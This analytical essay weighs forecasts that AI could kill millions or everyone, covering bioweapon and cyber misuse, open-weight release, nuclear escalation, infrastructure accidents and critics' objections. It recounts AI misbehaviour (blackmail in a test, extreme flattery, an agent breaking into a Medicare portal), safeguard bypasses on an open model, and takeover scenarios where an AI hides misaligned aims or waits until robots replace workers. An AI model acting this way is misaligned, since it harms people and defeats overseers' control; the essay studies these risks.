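This view's biggest assumption is that a lack of knowledge and planning is what stops would-be killers. Amodei describes an AI that, like technical support, would guide an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months and fix what goes wrong. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also acknowledges that models without safeguards "could lower the barrier to entry" for such weapons (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

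Failing to rule something out is much weaker than showing that it happens, though. A person with perfect instructions still needs materials, practical skill and months of work without being noticed. If those are the real obstacles, the last column of the table is closer to the truth than the middle one. AGI would not settle the matter either, since an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work would have the knowledge but might not be able to do the laboratory work. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices with practical tasks are better evidence than any test of a model's knowledge.

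The argument also assumes that defense doesn't improve as much as attack. This is most plausible for disease, which spreads by itself, while people must organize detection, vaccination and treatment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the US population and half of Europe's within 100 days of its discovery. Amodei wants more investment in early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines, but he expects prevention to remain the main defense.

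Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computing. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But defenders can use the same abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that organizations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with cyberattacks. He also thinks these attacks are much less likely to kill people, so the assumption about defense is most plausible in the field where the potential death toll is highest.

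The remaining assumption is that safeguards fail or are absent. How plausible that is depends largely on how a company releases its model.

### What release changes

When a company offers a model as a hosted service, the model stays on computers the company controls. The company can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model altogether. Its safeguards are imperfect, but when someone gets around one, the company can repair it for all users once it finds out. Anthropic runs a separate filter that looks for help with biological weapons. Amodei says the filter accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will go without one to save money.

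Nobody can do that with open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists what goes missing in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines where no one is watching. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." It also describes real benefits. Users can keep their data to themselves and adapt the model to their own work, nobody can change or discontinue it without their consent, and some safety research requires access to the weights. The safety argument against open weights therefore applies mainly to models with dangerous abilities, and most of the dispute is about which models those are. (A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would create the same problem, possibly without the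 public knowing.)

Some open models are released with few working safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that a malicious user might also request, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but their finding is consistent with SaferAI's.

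A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says it deliberately reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working attacks on software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is harder to get around than training a model to refuse, because there is no refusal for the user to switch off. Someone with enough skill and computing power could still try to train the ability back in.

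Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and the estimates depend on what is being measured:

- **Overall ability:** On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
- **Hacking:** In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
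- **Public and private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the longer gap may be closer to the truth.

All of these estimates compare publicly available models, so the gap is wider if a company has a better model it hasn't released, as Raschka points out. If the pattern held for AGI, people could download a comparable system three to ten months after the first hosted one appeared. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A few months is enough to fix a lot of software but not to build up a country's defenses against epidemics. But none of the three lists above measures biology separately, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking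 results.

### Rare and incompetent killers

No terrorist group has killed 10,000 people in a single attack. Aum Shinrikyo had followers, money and years to prepare. It spent around $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, by an estimate that Righetti cites, and sought both nuclear and biological weapons, according to Bostrom. Yet its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, so it is fair to ask why someone acting alone with a chatbot would kill more.

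*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the same cult to argue the opposite, claiming that similar groups with AI assistance "could achieve far more devastating results." A group's incompetence is reassuring only if it lasts, and it's the weakness AI is most likely to fix. But whether AI would have saved Aum's program depends on why it failed. The cult clearly had enough money. If it lacked knowledge, expert advice from an AI would have helped enormously, but if the problem was clumsy laboratory work or bad management, advice might not have been enough.

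AI has less effect on how rare such people are. Amodei says the "best objection" to his view is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. The disease might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and months of careful work would bore most people who fantasize about violence. He expects a delay between when such attacks become widely possible and when the first one happens. But he calls this "very flimsy protection," because the 9/11 hijackers showed that ideological terrorists can be patient, and because one successful attack would be enough. Even if only one person in ten million were willing, that would be about 800 people worldwide.

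The historical record doesn't show how many people would be willing to kill on this scale. Righetti notes that researchers usually attribute the absence of man-made epidemics to the difficulty of causing one, which also helps explain why so few people have tried. Attempts could become more common if it became easier. On the other hand, nearly every adult in a rich country can already get a car or a kitchen knife, and very few use them to kill strangers, which suggests that the share who try can stay tiny even when almost everyone is able to. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it easier for individuals to cause mass destruction.

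The objection does lower the estimate, but Righetti's rates of well under one attempt per million able people per year already allow for it. It would defeat the argument only if almost no one were willing to make an attempt, which is hard to believe given the example of Aum alone.

### War between states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their leaders don't need AI to kill millions, but AI could give them stronger reasons to attack. Bostrom explains how with an example from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so whichever side struck first could expect devastating retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. The side that struck first might now escape mostly unharmed, while the side that waited would be destroyed. Each government might attack because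 it feared that the other was about to, even if neither belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom doesn't mention AI in that passage, but AI could play this role if it became good enough at finding submarines in sensor data or at disabling an enemy's communications. A government that wrongly believed its rival had such a system would feel the same pressure to strike early.

AI could also speed up war. If one side's systems choose targets and recommend responses within seconds, the other side has a reason to stop waiting for human approval. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system, or a person with only ten seconds to decide, might have acted on the warning.

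This version of the argument avoids the main weakness of the terrorism argument, because the weapons already exist and trained crews operate them. Its weak point is its claim that AI would upset the nuclear balance. Both sides would use AI, which might help to hide submarines as well as to find them, and governments that understand the danger can keep people in charge of nuclear launches. Limits on what the public can download would make little difference, since a major power can build its own systems.

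### Accidents in critical infrastructure

People could also die if AI systems made mistakes while running essential services. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "cascading failures across interconnected infrastructure" among the harms that no single actor intends.

The danger comes from many operators relying on the same system. Suppose that 100 regional power companies use AI to manage their grids, and that each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about one region a year has a blackout, and its neighbors can send electricity and repair crews. If all 100 companies use the same model and the fault is in the model, the average is still one failure per year, but all 100 regions lose power together in one year out of 100, on average, and the safety record from the other years shows no failures.

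Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most services recovered within days, and far fewer than a million people died. To kill that many, a failure would probably have to cut off power, clean water or food across a large area for weeks, with nobody able to run the equipment by hand. Most utilities can still run their equipment by hand, so the accident argument is weaker than the ones about terrorism and war, but it would become stronger if utilities laid off the staff who know how to do this.

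## The view that these forecasts are hyperbolic

Most critics of the extinction forecasts don't think AI is harmless. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous," though the subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" each other. The critics all believe that predictions of extinction rest on bad reasoning, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

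Pinker's letter was a response to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. On September 20, 2026, Alexander had invited him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he regards such debates as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool," and the two argued in writing until late November.

### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

Since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker has argued that stories of AI conquest rest on confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence and the drive to dominate occur together in people because natural selection produced both, often favoring ancestors who competed over status and territory. AI didn't evolve this way, so Pinker sees no reason for it to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination."

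Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 exchange, answered that phrase with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The chess program Stockfish takes over the board without feeling any lust for territory. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a drive to dominate, but MIRI's argument relies instead on AI systems having open-ended, long-term goals. Pinker would do better to question that assumption.

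Pinker also objects to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. He argues that a machine able to conquer the world would have to understand people extremely well, so it would know that the owner didn't want this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who similarly doesn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values."

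This was a good objection to the way people often described the danger in the 2010s, with a programmer writing down a goal badly and a machine carrying it out to the letter. The objection looks even better now that language models usually cope with vague instructions. But a system could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victims. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know exactly what its makers meant but to have picked up other aims during training. Pinker's point about understanding doesn't count against that. Mitchell's belief would, but it needs evidence that training makes a system care about people and not just predict what they want.

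### What intelligence can't do

Pinker's main argument in the letter is that intelligence has limits. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He thinks people who predict doom instead treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to AI and ends in omniscience.

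In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his case does not require anything close to omniscience. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will at some point become more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

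Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 a critic of language models noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could add the trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots still couldn't tell that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." According to Alexander, an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion.

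Alexander defends treating intelligence as one quantity. He cites research on rats and primates that found a general factor, meaning that animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. This is a strong reply to the idea that AI will get better at a few things and stay very bad at the rest.

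That reply is weaker against Pinker's point about experiments, because a system that had read every medical paper still wouldn't know whether an untested drug worked. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania connects the discussion to diminishing returns, the idea that extra intelligence may help less and less after a certain point. For example, no amount of intelligence will tell anyone whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too quickly.

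Pinker's limit is less reassuring if mass killing would require little new knowledge. An AI would probably need a great many experiments to build the self-replicating machinery that MIRI imagines, but it would need far fewer to start a war with existing nuclear weapons. The limit is therefore a stronger objection to the exotic routes to extinction than to the familiar routes to millions of deaths.

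In November, Pinker returned to the subject in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the race ending of *AI 2027* and notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points" and declares him the winner by two and a half points to one. Although the two men's tone suggests a much wider disagreement, Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

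### AI depends on people

Robbins mentions another of Pinker's arguments, that AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity protects us from an apocalypse. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, had already made this argument in detail in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing the environment it needs, and that intelligence isn't the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

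Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't currently do any of these things to us:

- **Competing for resources:** People supply AI with its energy, chips and raw materials, so it has no reason to fight them for these things.
- **Hunting:** AI has no way to hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction.
- **Changing the environment:** People decide how many data centers to build and how to power them.

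Critics of these forecasts think a superintelligence would see that it depends on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to keep them alive. This dependence would end only if mining, shipping, power generation, chipmaking, data-center construction and cable laying could all run without human workers. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each step toward full automation gives people a chance to stop automating.

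The list is valuable because it replaces a vague fear with conditions that people can check. It also provides a strong argument against sudden extinction, because a superintelligence that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity.

But a hostile AI that depends on people could wait until it no longer needs them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can replace human workers. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence could get what it needs through people, by making money in financial markets, impersonating someone or persuading the public. Richards and colleagues foresee that AI could manipulate people, but their remedy is AI literacy and better software, modelled on training employees to spot phishing emails. That seems inadequate against a system assumed to be more persuasive than any person.

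The conditions are also more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Companies want to automate mines, warehouses and factories to save money, and an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could help design the robots. Someone who thinks full automation is unlikely by 2050 should think it considerably more likely if AGI arrives in 2030.

Even in its strongest form, the argument doesn't show that everyone would be safe. An AI that relied on human industry would need the people who run the power plants and chip factories, along with those who feed and supply them, but it might not need all eight billion people. Richards and colleagues themselves write that AI could accidentally cause or play a part in the deaths of "many, potentially even millions, of people," and give the example of AI behaving unexpectedly in an automated nuclear strike system. They think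 a flawed and fairly stupid AI is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Their essay therefore doesn't rebut forecasts of millions of deaths.

### Unexamined assumptions

Pinker complained in 2023 that people who worry about AI lay out "a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023)). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for such assumptions in the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, each of which at least two of the three researchers read.

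Bareis and colleagues object that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, starting from the Turing test, so it appears as a rival from the outset. Others link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, and one predicts that an AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality." Few of the papers discuss who would own the infrastructure, what governments would do or how much power the big technology companies have. Bareis and colleagues also warn about what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called the "foreshortening of the conditional," in which an author begins with "if AI could do this" and soon treats the "if" as a fact that demands an urgent response.

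These are fair criticisms of a weak body of work, but they miss the best-known arguments. MIRI's definition of a goal-oriented system, for instance, doesn't require consciousness. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that books, blogs and other publications without peer review dominate this debate, but they left them out because they expected indexed journals to have higher standards of argument. That choice excludes many of the texts people argue about, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a year after their search. Their account of the politics is also shaky. They name the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the center of American policy, although he published an essay in 2023 dismissing the idea that AI would kill us.

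An unexamined assumption can still be true, and Bareis and colleagues don't claim to have shown that loss of control is impossible. They say that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. They advise spending less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on what would have to be in place for it to happen. This is good advice for forecasters, but following it could raise a probability estimate as easily as lower it.

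### Is the theory testable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack Yudkowsky and Soares more directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and they begin the paper by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no testable predictions about any system that exists before superintelligence. Every day, millions of people use AI in situations that were not in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence, because companies train their chatbots to act friendly and many aims could lead to the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the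 office is trying to poison everyone. He could be, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The analogy is less helpful than it looks. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about human beings, including how seldom they poison their colleagues. Nobody has that kind of experience with systems more capable than people.

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument against the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can shape behavior only through genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it has more in common with bringing up a child. Children raised in a society that condemns lending money at interest, for example, will mostly condemn it too. Barnett and colleagues conclude that you do get what you train for, contrary to Soares's slogan.

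They also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expect AI systems to spend a long time being, like Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but unable to take over the world. During that time, developers can find and fix problems. OpenAI did so from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and its models became much easier to control.

A LessWrong user called S.K. answered the essay almost line by line. No existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with dangerous aims would gain nothing by trying, and the fact that none has tried tells us little. Upbringing is less reliable than the example of moneylending suggests, since societies have also condemned extramarital sex, with mixed results. As for finding problems early, the fictional company in *AI 2027* improves its systems step by step and still overlooks the misalignment of one of them, because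 nobody can read its reasoning. (This shows only that such a failure is conceivable.)

Writers also disagree about whether AI's known misbehavior is "alien." Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as blackmail in a test, extreme flattery, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues say that people do all of these things. S.K. replies that human drives aren't reassuring, since they produced the Nazis, and that Grok went wrong after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. has the stronger argument, because whether a dangerous aim resembles a human one makes little difference to the people it threatens.

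After somebody reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that a logical argument about future systems doesn't need examples from present ones. An argument can be valid without data, but its premises are claims about the world. If the premise about training is true, there should be some evidence of it in the behavior of systems already trained.

A hypothetical example shows what each side can reasonably claim. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that training produces dangerous aims. If it does, a model will still pass a particular safety test 90% of the time, because a model with dangerous aims would usually behave well. If training works, the pass rate will be 95%. When a model passes, your estimate that training produces dangerous aims falls from 50% to 49%. When a model fails, the estimate rises to 67%, because failure is twice as likely if training produces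 dangerous aims.

So Yudkowsky and Soares can treat good behavior as weak evidence and bad behavior as stronger evidence without contradicting themselves, but they can't ignore good behavior altogether. If bad behavior supports a theory, good behavior must count against it at least slightly, as Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 essay. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions in advance, because without them it is too easy to decide afterward that any result was expected. Their essay came out before several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had carried out real hacks. Those hacks weren't plots to kill anyone, but one would expect to find such problems, and learn whether developers can fix them, in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe.

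If the theory is untestable, that removes a reason to believe that extinction is 90% likely, without giving a reason to believe that it is only 0.1% likely. Barnett and colleagues argue against the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. They accept that AI poses specific risks, and their argument gives no reason to worry less about a terrorist with a pathogen.

### Distraction from present harms

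Some critics care less about whether the forecasts are true than about their effects. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from newspapers and blogs, talk of existential risk does four things:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward the future.
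- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

As a result, according to the argument, society neglects the harm that AI is doing now through misinformation, biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on immediate problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Public interest in AI ethics also held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some tradeoffs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

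One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and the warnings reached a far larger audience in September 2026, so repeating the exercise now might give a different result.

After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" is making it worse. If he is right, companies should pay more attention to ordinary security. But people who fear a rogue superintelligence also want AI agents to stay out of other people's computers, so the break-in is a poor example of one concern drawing attention away from another.

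Richards and colleagues give a better example. Restricting the release of open models might prevent a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They object to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't want to end research on it. They point out that society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids. But that is reasonable partly because astronomers have counted the large asteroids and worked out how often they hit the Earth, and nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

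These forecasts may do real harm by distracting people from other problems, but that isn't evidence that the forecasts are wrong about how many people AI will kill.

### Human failings

Swoboda and colleagues describe other critics who argue that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are good reasons to reduce them anyway. These critics conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

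It is hard to decide what counts as a human failing. Suppose several research groups each do sensible work, and somebody combines their results into something dangerous without checking. If this counts as a human failing, then every technological disaster is the result of human failings, and we can't use the argument to decide what to fix. If only particular failings count, we have to find out which ones matter by studying how a disaster might happen, including in the scenarios that we should ignore according to the argument.

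The argument also doesn't lower the expected number of deaths. Reckless generals and terrorists can kill millions of people with AI's help, and someone who considers them the real danger holds a view close to Amodei's and Franzen's. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the premise too, since they blame people for racing to build a machine without knowing how to control it.

### Marketing and motives

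Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself." Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) distinguishes three motives that people attribute to the companies. The first is to sell their products, because a product that could kill everyone sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The second is to distract the press, because stories about extinction take up newspaper space that might otherwise go to plagiarism and water use. The third is to limit competition, because the government might allow only a few large companies to build AI if it is that dangerous.

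Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false." He points out that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Industries also tend to play down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues note about tobacco.

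This evidence shows that the companies didn't invent the warnings to sell AI, though they may still use them to their advantage. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also favor rules that happen to hurt his competitors, so "clearly false" is too strong for the claim about regulation.

The critics also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated are promoting much of the hostility toward people who warn about it. He concedes that many of the groups giving the warnings are well funded too. Barnett and colleagues run a company that depends on automation, and a Google executive co-wrote the essay on AI's dependence on people. Because people on both sides have motives, those motives can't show whether AI is dangerous.

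Psychological explanations of the fear of AI also don't show that the fear is mistaken. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander mocks the theory that technologists fear AI because they see their own ruthlessness in it. He offers a matching theory of black holes, in which star physicists like Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, and so imagine stars that suck up everything around them. Black holes exist, however plausible that account of the physicists' motives sounds.

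People's motives affect how far to trust their word. This hardly matters when anyone can check the evidence, but much of the evidence here is private, including MIRI's years of failed research. If Anthropic's employees would issue the same warnings whether or not they were true, those warnings shouldn't raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Coxon is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he had resigned.

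The charge of poor judgment is stronger than the charge of marketing. Safety jobs attract people who already fear AI, and many of them read the same essays and talk to each other, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached their views separately. Expertise in training language models also gives someone no special knowledge of epidemics, nuclear strategy or how long a power grid can run without its staff, and a forecast of deaths depends on all of these. Neither camp has a perfect forecasting record. Pinker badly underestimated how fast language models would improve, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has already pushed back his date for AGI.

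### Everyone or millions?

None of these objections, even if it succeeded completely, would rule out a million deaths.

| Objection | Extinction by a rogue AI | At least a million deaths by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate | Less likely | Little change where people do the killing |
| Intelligence can't replace experiments | Much less likely to happen suddenly | Somewhat less likely, but existing weapons need little new science |
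| AI depends on people | Very unlikely until industry can run itself | Little change |
| The assumptions are unexamined or untestable | Very high estimates lose support | No change |
| Talk of doom is a distraction | No change | No change |
| Human failings are the real danger | Less likely | No change, or more likely |
| The warnings are marketing | Insiders' word counts for less | Insiders' word counts for less |

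Of the two invented forecasters from earlier, A gave a 14% chance to AI killing at least a million people by 2050, and B gave 8%. Suppose that 12 of A's 14 percentage points came from a rogue superintelligence and the other 2 from misuse and accidents, while nearly all of B's 8 came from misuse and accidents. If the critics convinced them both that a rogue superintelligence was impossible, A's estimate would drop to 2% and B's would hardly change. B, whose estimate started lower, would then think a million deaths about four times as likely as A did.

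## The view that even a small probability is enough to act on

Some people who worry about AI say only that nobody can rule out a disaster, and that even a small chance of AI killing everyone justifies research and precautions. A person can hold this view while expecting AI to turn out well, and without deciding whether Yudkowsky or Pinker is right about superintelligence.

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, had nearly dismissed the risk before he came to this view. In January 2025 he and Yudkowsky recorded a three-hour conversation that was never released. Gowers says this was probably because he had little to offer beyond what he sees as the first layer of the debate, the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear about the risk. The next layers are the standard replies and the answers to those replies. He had also avoided learning more because he feared where it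 might lead. He wondered whether, if he came to think there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying to reduce it.

Then Jacob Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be and the stakes were so high. In October 2026 he wrote that he was still "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position on the risk.

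In his essay, Tsimerman calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a cut from 5% to 4.9%, because a thousandth of 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. Cutting a 5% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only about 415,000 lives in expectation. Nobody has shown that an institute of mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and Tsimerman himself thinks a treaty to slow AI development would probably do much more.

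### The basic argument

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, addresses fellow philosophers who confidently dismiss the danger. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later.
2. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
3. We can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
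4. A credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment calls for urgent research and precautions, and a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

The first premise, that superintelligence is inevitable, may be false, since superintelligence might require breakthroughs that never come. But the argument barely depends on that premise, because if there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that is enough to act on whether or not it is inevitable in the long run.

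Critics have attacked the second premise by pointing to the field's past. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* notes that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. An AI researcher who replied to Chappell put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%, arguing that today's models can't recognize which abilities they lack and then learn them. He also cited Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's computing machine, which came about a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

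Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of startling progress, when many experts take it seriously, than in an average decade. He's right, and a 1% chance is a modest claim. A history of premature predictions is a good reason to lower an estimate from 50% to 10%, but it doesn't justify being 99% sure that today's predictions are premature too. The researcher's doubts about current models also look weaker after a year in which AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results.

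The third premise is harder to assess because "can't be confident" is not a probability. Another person who replied to Chappell guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative model that suggested otherwise. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that when the future is this uncertain, we should doubt any particular prediction, including extinction. Critics call this the "safe uncertainty fallacy," because not knowing whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen* added that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. It therefore counts against both the estimate of one in ten million and MIRI's estimate of 90%.

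Objections to the fourth premise mostly concern priorities. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Others say that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, or that nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The last objection is the weakest, because researchers can already test whether existing AI agents obey instructions and stay inside their limits, though it is unclear how much researchers can learn from those tests about a superintelligence.

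Chappell's 1% is the chance of *building* a technology that we might not survive, which is higher than the chance of dying from it. None of these objections raises this gap in the argument. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of being built and, once built, a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. If the chance of it killing everyone were 1%, the risk would be 0.01%.

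### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. For extinction alone, with 8.3 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8.3 billion multiplied by the probability of extinction.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 83,000 |
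| 1% | 83 million | 8.3 million |
| 10% | 830 million | 83 million |

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the average toll is 83 million deaths. That average is useful for comparing precautions, but it isn't a forecast, because in 99 of 100 equally likely futures AI doesn't cause extinction and in the other it kills everyone. Insurers likewise use average losses to price fire cover, even though most of the houses they insure won't burn.

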